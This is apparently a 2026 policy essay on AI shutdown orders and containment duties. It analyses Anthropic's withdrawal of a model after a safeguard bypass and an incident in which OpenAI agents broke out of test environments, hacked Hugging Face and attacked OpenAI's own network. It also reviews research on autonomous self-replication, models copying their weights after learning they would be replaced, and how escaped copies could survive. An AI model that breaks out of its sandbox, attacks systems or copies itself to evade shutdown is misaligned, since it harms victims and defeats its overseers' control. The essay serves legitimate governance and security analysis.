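Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. As Perez explains, it was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 used programs called classifiers to screen requests and divert questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. The order covered only foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. The government cited a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and already known, but complied. According to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

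The withdrawal worked because Anthropic hosted the models, the government knew which company to contact, and Anthropic was willing to obey an order it disagreed with. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download copies that the order could not have stopped.

Even so, Anthropic could stop the access that the government objected to only by stopping everyone's access. A developer can fully control a copy and still be unable to carry out a narrow order without shutting out users whom the order does not mention.

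Control also let Anthropic repair the service. It trained a new classifier to block the bypass and restored access in stages. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 got the new safeguard, whereas someone with a downloaded copy could have declined to install it.

The order's legal basis was less certain. Perez notes that the government has not published the order, and that an executive order issued a week earlier did not give anyone the power to halt a deployed model. Anthropic was technically able to stop the model whether or not the order had a legal basis.

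### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI controlled the models that broke into Hugging Face but did not know that those models were responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

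#### Where the weights were

OpenAI was running both models in its own evaluation environment. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it later moved the research model's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) to restricted storage. It removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. These measures imply that the weights were on OpenAI's systems, so the company could have stopped the agents by halting inference.

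#### What ended the activity

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC the next day, many of them stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. It did not identify the process or check the ends of the runs to confirm this.

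OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), so its staff probably did not end those runs to protect Hugging Face.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them removed from a customer's machine that they were using as a base. Neither company had any control over the weights. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a general pattern. When an organisation's agents start to interact with other organisations' systems, many of the available controls belong to somebody else.

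The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not shut down OpenAI's agents. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research network from 13 to 19 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

#### How long the source remained unknown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company could not identify the model but thought it might be a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model with published weights. A developer could have stopped the attack at its source by halting a model it hosted, but nobody could have halted every copy of a model with published weights.

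On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the models responsible, but did not know they were its own.

This began to change at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network triggered a security alert. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, but they still had not connected that activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.

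OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their evidence on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, but nobody had put the two companies' evidence together until then.

Nine days had passed since the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data, and a week since Hugging Face had locked them out. During that time, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to order. To be sure of including the right one, the official would have had to order every company with a sufficiently capable model to shut it down, which would have been hard to justify when the attack might have come from a downloaded copy.

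#### Stopping copies after their discovery

After OpenAI knew the source, it needed several days to stop everything. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

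That was ten days after the alert, and the copy was on the developer's own systems. A developer can't stop all the copies it controls unless it knows where they are. OpenAI says it is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. A shutdown duty could require companies to have such tools before an incident, which is a good argument for the duty.

OpenAI did not need to stop every copy of every model involved. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for its own analysis after the attack, so that model was evidently still running. The copies that joined the attack had reduced safeguards, unlike those in commercial use. A law that required a developer to stop a whole model whenever one copy misbehaved would have forced OpenAI to shut down its commercial service too.

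OpenAI appears to have had a chance to act earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, the on-call staff investigated another alert, traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

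OpenAI could have stopped its agents for breaking its rules, without knowing that they would later attack Hugging Face. But it could not have responded to the attack by stopping the responsible copies until someone had identified them.

Better monitoring could shorten this delay. OpenAI now checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, having improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. But the claim is plausible, because the developer can watch its own copies in a way that an outside victim cannot.

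### The shrinking-duty objection

If a shutdown duty covers only the copies a developer controls, a developer that gives up control of some copies is responsible for fewer. Suppose two companies each supply a model to ten partners. One insists on a right to stop every copy, so it must set up a shutdown procedure with each partner and test that it works. The other hands over the weights without asking for that right, so its duty covers only the copies it runs itself, and it has less to do than the more careful company.

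Theft has a similar effect. A developer whose weights are stolen because of poor security might fully comply with the shutdown duty by shutting down the copies it still controls, although the stolen copy is the one most likely to cause harm.

One reply is that developers have much stronger reasons not to lose their weights, since a thief could use a model that was very expensive to develop, or sell it to a competitor. No sensible company would accept that loss to avoid paying for an off switch. This reply is convincing for theft but less so for partners, because a company can give up the right to stop a partner's copy without losing any money, and doing so might even make customers more willing to buy.

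A second reply is that other duties continue after control ends, notably the duty to report an escape and liability for the harm it causes.

A reporting duty gives the authorities and possible victims a chance to look for the copy. S.B. 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of a covered model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker because it does not count theft by a person as a covered incident, so a company would not have to tell the government about such a theft under that bill.

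Reporting also depends on the developer noticing the loss. In July, OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the day after discovering it, but this was five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have shortened that gap. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

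Liability gives a developer a reason to protect its weights before anything goes wrong. If it stored them carelessly and a thief used them to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence even though the developer could no longer stop the stolen copy. The developer might argue that the thief's crime was the real cause of the harm, but that argument would be weaker if the theft and the attack were foreseeable.

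But the hospital would first have to find out whose model it was. Arbel and colleagues make the same point about AI agents in general. Someone must trace an agent's action to a person or company before a court can hold them responsible for it. Proving where an escaped copy came from may be difficult, and a developer that expects to remain unidentified has less reason to worry about a lawsuit. The damage could also exceed what the developer can pay.

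These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. They show that a developer still has some responsibility after losing control. However, they depend on detection and proof, whereas the duty to keep a working off switch applies all the time.

The law on documents offers a more direct remedy. If the only duty were to produce documents, a party to a US lawsuit could avoid it by giving them away or letting somebody destroy them. Courts therefore impose a separate duty to preserve relevant documents once a party should expect a lawsuit, and can penalise a party that breaches it. The duty to produce still covers only documents under the party's control, but the party can't safely give up control to avoid it.

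A shutdown law could do the same for partners and customers by requiring the developer, whenever it supplies weights under a contract, to keep the right to demand that they stop running the model. The company in the example could then no longer reduce its duty by leaving that right out. The requirement would not help with stolen copies, because a thief has no contract with the developer.

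## What a shutdown order leaves running

Even if a developer stops every copy it controls on the day of a shutdown order, an escaped copy keeps running. How long it runs depends on its access to hardware and money, and on how quickly other people find and remove it.

### What an escaped copy needs

An escaped copy needs storage for its weights, hardware for inference, and either money or stolen access to keep using that hardware. If it has nowhere secure to run, it also needs a way to replace lost copies.

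People who hold a copy can provide all of this. A criminal group that steals a model can keep backups and pay for the servers, and its copy may run for years without replicating. When a model has copied itself onto a stranger's server, nobody is maintaining the copy, so the model would have to meet these needs itself. Research on replication mostly concerns this harder case.

Storage is the easiest requirement to meet, because the weights of the largest published models fit on a household hard drive. A stored copy uses no processors and attracts no attention, and someone can start it again long after a shutdown order appears to have worked.

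Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, while running it may take only a small cluster of them. The main constraint is memory, because the GPUs have to hold the model's weights while they calculate. A common data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13. Engineers can reduce that number by compressing the weights, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

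A government could plausibly monitor every site with 100,000 GPUs, but monitoring every site with 13 GPUs would be much harder. A copy outside the developer's control could therefore keep running with the capabilities it had when it left, although its holder would probably lack the hardware to train a successor from scratch.

Somebody also has to pay for the hardware. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that could fund their own operation. Such an agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its total costs for that period, including inference, servers, payment fees and failed attempts.

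One AI agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another model reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs could just about support itself, but the figures come from different systems, and the low running cost probably depends on many customers sharing the same hardware. An escaped copy of a one-terabyte model would need 13 GPUs to itself, which would cost nearly $4,400 a week to rent at $2 an hour each.

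Better-paid work has been difficult for agents. In a 2025 test of freelance projects that Qu and colleagues cite, leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Newer models would probably do better. An escaped copy could also avoid paying rent for servers by running on hacked machines, but a large model uses a lot of processing power, so the owner has a good chance of noticing.

Any single copy is therefore likely to be lost eventually, when the machine's owner finds it or a cloud company closes an unpaid account. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of copies can survive these losses if it produces new working copies faster than people take them down.

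### Evidence on self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested many of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its *RepliBench* tests divide replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the weights out, setting up on new computers and staying on them. *RepliBench* has 20 groups of tests, with 86 tasks in total. In one, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The tests run in a closed environment, with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

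In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of 20 groups of self-replication tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set themselves up on new computers and keep their access. Those last two abilities largely determine whether a copy outlasts a shutdown order.

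According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that fails the task for any one stage of replication probably cannot replicate, but a model that succeeds at each task separately may still fail to complete the stages in order without being caught. For example, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute considered the models it tested unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

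In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research instructed agents to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, excluding runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each installed a copy of Qwen, a model with published weights, rather than their own weights, which stayed with their developers. A smaller Qwen model copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In a further experiment, it took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from one machine to three others in different countries. The researchers then stopped it.

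Refusals greatly lowered some of these results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only about 15% of all runs. But a developer cannot rely on refusals to contain a stolen copy, because whoever holds the copy can train it further to stop refusing.

The target machines were also easy to break into, since each had a deliberate weakness and no additional defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

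In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence as large, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. That judgement predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network for six days.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". They found only two suitable studies, with conflicting results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models that did best in Palisade's tests. They also warn that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly. For example, a researcher could not responsibly release a self-replicating model on the internet to see whether it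 survives.

Anthropic ran the newest tests in October 2026, checking whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could complete many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. GLM-5.2, which is larger and has published weights, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed, as did stronger models.

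Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected small replicators that carried their own weights to follow soon after, but to spread slowly. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes, more memory than most television boxes have.

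All of this concerns whether models can replicate, which is separate from whether they would try to without being told. As of late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Palisade cites an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable computer cluster, and another in which some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers set up these situations, so the results show that attempts can happen but not how often they would in ordinary use.

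There is no publicly confirmed case of an escaped copy sustaining itself outside a laboratory. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of none. OpenAI's agents in July came closest in some respects, but their models ran on OpenAI's own servers throughout. The lack of a known case is only moderately reassuring, because a copy on private hardware could run for a long time without anyone else noticing.

### Illustration: five copies left outside

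Suppose a developer controls 100,000 copies of a model, and five more have escaped. An authority orders a shutdown, and within an hour the developer stops all 100,000, which is 99.995% of the copies in existence.

If the five outside copies double in number every 10 days, there are 10 after 10 days and 320 after 60. If people remove copies faster than new ones appear, the number falls, eventually to zero.

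A simple formula covers both cases. Let *b* be the average number of new copies that each outside copy makes per day, and *r* the fraction of outside copies removed per day. If there are N₀ outside copies at the start, the expected number after *t* days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − r)t)

The number of copies doubles every 10 days if *b* − *r* is about 0.069. For example, each copy might make 0.10 new copies a day while people remove 3.1% of all copies a day. The table compares this case with one where people remove 15% a day.

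| Days after the order | Expected copies, 3.1% removed a day | Expected copies, 15% removed a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 320 | 0.2 |

With an expected number of 0.2, there are usually no copies left. If each copy's fate is independent of the others, the chance that all of them are gone after 60 days is about 92%, but that doesn't prove that none remain.

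The number of controlled copies, 100,000, does not appear in the formula. Stopping those copies does not directly change *b* or *r*, so the number of outside copies follows the same path whether the developer obeys the order within an hour or ignores it.

The number of copies that escaped matters, especially when it is small. Under the growing scenario, a single escaped copy would have a 31% chance of dying out, because somebody might remove it before it replicated. With five independent copies, the chance that all of them die out falls to 0.3%. But real copies may share a weakness. If all five were on the same cloud company's servers, that company could remove them together.

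Doubling also cannot continue indefinitely. If each copy of a one-terabyte model needs 13 GPUs, 320 copies would need 4,160 GPUs. At the same doubling rate, the outside copies would reach 100,000 after about 143 days and need 1.3 million GPUs, 13 times the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model. They would probably run out of money or accessible hardware long before then. A much smaller model could spread further but would be less capable.

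### How dangerous outside copies could be

In its 2024 rogue replication threat model, METR treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In an ordinary cyberattack, the authorities can look for the people in charge. A population of self-replicating agents might have nobody in charge and no central server, so stopping it would require disabling every copy, since any copy that was missed could start the process again.

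Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Barnett agrees that stopping a catastrophically dangerous model of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult. He cites a RAND report that discusses disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet. Even those measures might fail, and they would do enormous damage.

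Barnett also points out that a system can be good at spreading without being able to cause large-scale harm. Computer viruses have survived for years in this way. The danger depends on what the copies can do, how many there are, and how hard they are to remove.

Many escaped copies would probably die out. They would have to earn money or keep finding new machines while companies changed their security and closed suspicious accounts. Qu and colleagues note that small errors tend to build up over long tasks, and that agents can lose abilities when they try to modify themselves. An unattended copy would have no person to repair such a failure, and would have to diagnose it using the same system that had gone wrong.

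Copies might also survive but stay few. O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. This is a strong reason to doubt that a large model could spread from one company to another, but a weaker one for rented servers, since cloud customers routinely transfer files of that size.

Surviving copies would gradually fall behind newer models. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent models with published weights performed about as well as leading private models released four to seven months earlier. If a private model escaped today, a criminal might therefore be able to download a similarly capable model within about half a year. The escaped copy would keep its capabilities, but it would add less to what criminals could already do, and defenders would have better models to use against it.

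This gap was six to ten months in 2025 and has since narrowed, so an escaped copy now loses its advantage sooner. The main exception would be a model able to automate AI research, whose copies might not fall behind. Barnett warns that such a model could rapidly improve AI methods through inference alone, without the hardware normally needed for training.

AI companies have been inconsistent about the risk of autonomous replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, OpenAI no longer counts it among the capabilities that can delay a release. Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in 2026, but by October was warning that small models might be months away from replicating autonomously.

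For now, a stolen copy run by a capable group seems a more immediate danger than copies that sustain themselves. The group can supply hardware and money, and correct the model's mistakes. The group could do serious damage with one copy, even if the model could not replicate. The danger from self-sustaining copies is less certain, but models have improved so quickly in Palisade's tests that it would be unwise to rely on their present weaknesses.

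### When stopping the controlled copies helps

A shutdown order may prevent further escapes, for example by interrupting a model that is still copying its weights elsewhere. If the copying has already finished, the copies the developer still controls might try the same thing in similar circumstances, because they have the same weights. The developer has good reason to keep them off until it understands how the first copy escaped.

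Halting inference does much less to prevent theft by a person. The thief wants the stored file, which is just as easy to copy when the model is not running. The developer needs to revoke the thief's access and change the encryption keys instead.

A shutdown can also end cooperation between controlled and outside copies. Agents in the developer's data centre could send an outside copy money, passwords or useful code, which would raise *b* or lower *r* in the example. Stopping the agents would remove that help. The order has this effect only if the controlled copies are actually helping, and having the same weights is not evidence that they are.

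A shutdown order is most effective when the model's weights have never left the developer's control. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few small text files and an open-source agent program. These agents can spread by copying the files to new machines, but they rely on a model hosted by a commercial developer. If that developer halted inference, thousands of them would stop working at once, unless they could connect to another model.

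### When it costs more than it gains

A shutdown cuts off everyone who uses the model through its developer, but not anyone who holds an outside copy. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June, for example, cyber-defenders lost access to it. There is no evidence that anyone had stolen the weights, but if a criminal group had, it would still have had the model after the withdrawal.

A shutdown order could indirectly make the outside copies harder to remove by taking the model away from defenders. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each outside copy makes 0.10 new ones a day, and defenders use the model to find and remove 15% of the outside copies each day. The expected number falls from five to 0.2 in 60 days. If the shutdown reduces the removal rate to 5%, the expected number instead rises to about 100.

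Defenders lose less if another company's model is nearly as good, because they can switch to it, perhaps after a few difficult days. They lose the most when the shut-down model is well ahead of its competitors, which is also when a stolen copy is most dangerous.

Investigators may also need to run the developer's copy of the model. Experiments on it can help predict what the outside copy will do, unless somebody has changed the outside copy since it escaped. A ban on all inference would prevent these experiments, so a shutdown order should make an exception for closely supervised research.

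Automatic shutdowns would also discourage developers from reporting escapes. A company that expected to lose its main product as soon as it reported a theft would have a reason to delay, or to avoid looking closely at ambiguous evidence. Until it reported the theft, other organisations would not know to search for the copy.

The right response therefore depends on how the copy got out. If the model copied its own weights, the developer should halt the controlled copies at once and restore them only after finding and closing the escape route. If a person stole the weights and the controlled copies are behaving normally, a full shutdown would achieve little and could do considerable harm.

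The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a narrower order that stops the developer's most autonomous agents while preserving access for vetted defenders. But the developer must be able to separate them from other users, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June shows that this is not always possible.

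## A duty to prevent copies from escaping

A containment duty requires a developer to keep a model's weights from leaving its control without permission. It covers theft, accidental exposure and self-exfiltration, and it does not depend on anyone finding a lost copy. Once a copy escapes, the duty has failed, and the law can only punish the developer or make it pay.

### Three forms of the duty

A legislature could require specified precautions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which the developer is liable for any escape even if the developer was careful.

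A law can list required precautions, such as encrypting the weights and logging every access to them. Developers then know in advance what they have to do, and an inspector can find a missing precaution before anyone exploits the gap. But the list can go out of date, and a developer that has completed it has no legal reason to do more.

Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer must do what a sensible developer would do in its position, given the likelihood of an escape, the harm it could cause and the cost of preventing it. The standard rises as attackers improve, without new legislation. However, a developer may not learn exactly what the law required until a court rules on an escape.

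Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge the developer's security. The developer has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, including precautions no regulator has thought of. It might also decide that a very dangerous model is not worth keeping. But if no precaution would have stopped an escape, strict liability only determines who pays for the resulting harm.

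Suppose a state intelligence service finds a flaw in a remote-access program before its maker does. The service uses the flaw to enter a developer's network, steals the key to the encrypted weights, and copies the weights out over three months, slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic. The developer had vetted its staff and logged every access, but nobody was watching for slow transfers.

If the law lists precautions and none of them covers outgoing traffic, the developer has complied and owes nothing. If one of them does, the developer was in breach before the theft began, and a regulator could have fined it early enough to help prevent the theft.

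Under a reasonable-care standard, the developer would argue that no private company can be expected to defeat an intelligence service. This is a good argument about the break-in, since nobody outside the service knew of the flaw. It is weaker for the following three months, especially if other leading developers monitor their outgoing traffic, and the developer could lose on that point alone.

Under strict liability, the developer is liable whatever precautions it took. How much it pays depends on whether the law penalises the escape itself or only the harm that follows. An intelligence service that stole a copy would probably use it secretly, so the victims might never learn where an attack came from, and the developer might pay nothing under a law that compensated only proven harm. A fixed penalty for each escape solves that problem but gives the developer a reason to hide a theft that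 only it has noticed.

### What existing law requires

S.B. 1047 took the reasonable-care approach. The California Legislature's final text required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training a covered model. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. A state intelligence service fits that description. The developer in the example could have argued that its protections were reasonable, but not that the duty excluded such an attacker.

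This clause did not mention models that copy their own weights. A model that broke into the server storing its weights would have gained unauthorised access, which the clause covered. But if an engineer had mistakenly given the model permission to read the weights, its access would arguably have been authorised. A broader clause would have helped here, because it required reasonable care to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

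The bill let developers choose their security methods, as the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. That comparison could have protected a careless developer if the rest of the industry was careless too, although under the bill no factor was conclusive.

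A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. This penalty would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, so a court might have ordered a developer to repair weak security before anyone exploited it. The governor vetoed the bill, so it gives California no such power.

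Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The EU's Code of Practice sets out what adequate security could involve. Under its security commitments, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state, as well as any others it expects. The signatory must then achieve a list of objectives, for which the Code specifies measures:

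- Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory.
- Review at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights.
- Limit the rate at which data can leave through the interfaces to the weights.
- Run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

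The Code treats self-exfiltration as an insider threat, alongside dishonest employees. This is sensible because a model already works inside the developer's network and may have passwords and permissions that an outsider would have to steal.

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. New models are often overtaken within a year, so the exemption could soon apply to many that needed protection when they were new.

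Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still have adequate security. It can show this in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

California's S.B. 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry on the law. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company.

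The developer chooses how ambitious its plan is. It breaks the law if it promises to monitor outgoing traffic and fails to do so, but if it never makes that promise, it can comply even while a thief copies the weights. The ban on materially false or misleading statements makes empty promises risky, but it might also encourage developers to promise less.

S.B. 53 also treats the theft of model weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the intelligence service's theft would not be reportable on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls could be reportable even if no one was injured, provided that the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. Some self-exfiltration attempts would therefore be reportable when an ordinary theft would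 not.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the state legislature passed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that version required reasonable cybersecurity protections, which would have let the state act against companies that failed to protect the public. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments and signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law borrows much of its structure from S.B. 53.

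The compliance news service GRIP quotes state senator Andrew Gounardes, who co-sponsored the act, as saying that large developers must write, publish and follow detailed plans, including for cybersecurity to prevent model theft. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

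| Instrument | Status | Security duty | When the state's theft would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 | Vetoed | Reasonable protections | If the developer's protections were unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adequate protection | If the protection was inadequate |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Listed objectives, with flexible measures | If the signatory missed an objective without an adequate alternative |
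| S.B. 53 | Binding | Publish a plan and follow it | If the developer broke its own plan |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a plan and follow it | If the developer broke its own plan |

None of these instruments makes a developer strictly liable for an escape. Of the binding laws, only the EU AI Act sets a minimum level of security that does not depend on the developer's promises, and the level it requires, "adequate", is very open to dispute.

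### How developers can keep weights in

The most detailed public guide to protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. It defines five security levels, each based on the most capable attackers a system at that level can probably stop.

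| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, with all copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
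| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | All the SL4 measures, with further restrictions added |

Stopping the theft in the example could require either SL4 or SL5, depending on how much the intelligence service wanted the model. By RAND's definition, the attackers at SL4 can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year. SL5 concerns the rare operations to which a leading state devotes its best people and tools. RAND lists measures for SL5 too, and a separate standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, was first published in 2026.

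A law that specifies precautions could adopt one of these levels, but RAND intended its lists to inform security teams, not to serve as a complete standard. The experts also disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can, so a legislature would have less reliable advice about states, which are the most dangerous attackers.

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND says many other controls depend on first centralising the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. A forgotten backup with a weak password can make elaborate protection elsewhere useless. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though he expected them to move the weights into data centres. OpenAI's slow search in July for the last checkpoint of its research model shows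 how easily even a large company can lose track of copies.

Most employees need only to run, test or measure the model, and a restricted interface can let them do this without giving them the weights. At SL3, RAND also recommends that more than one person approve sensitive operations, so bribing a single engineer should not be enough to steal the weights.

#### Isolated testing

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, so a developer cannot safely rely on a sandbox alone. If the weights are on a separate inference server, an agent that escapes the sandbox still has to break into that server to reach them. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3 for a similar reason.

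#### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. A thief can steal a password in a moment, but has to move about a terabyte to obtain one of the largest models. That transfer takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A limit of 1 megabit a second would therefore give the developer three months to notice the theft instead of less than a day. The extra time helps only if somebody is looking for the theft, since the intelligence service in the example succeeded because it had three months and nobody noticed.

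Thieves can also shorten the transfer. If they compress the weights to a quarter of their original size, it takes 23 days instead of 93. If they use ten separate connections, each with the same limit, the uncompressed file takes about nine days. An employee who carries the weights out on a hard drive avoids the limit altogether.

The limit also restricts legitimate use. If a chatbot's average reply is 5 kilobytes, a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry only 25 replies a second. That might be enough for a research server but not for a popular commercial service. A developer could give each inference server its own limit and watch for unusual traffic across all of them. Separate hardware has to enforce the limit for it to withstand an attacker who has taken over the server's software, which is why RAND includes this measure at SL4.

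#### The developers' own policies

Some developers have adopted similar measures voluntarily. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced that it would limit outgoing data from the systems that hold its model weights and require two people to authorise access to the weights. It did not claim that these measures would stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND security levels based on what a model can do.

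A company can weaken a voluntary policy at any time. S.B. 53 makes this somewhat harder, because a large developer must follow its published framework. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

#### Why the number of sites matters

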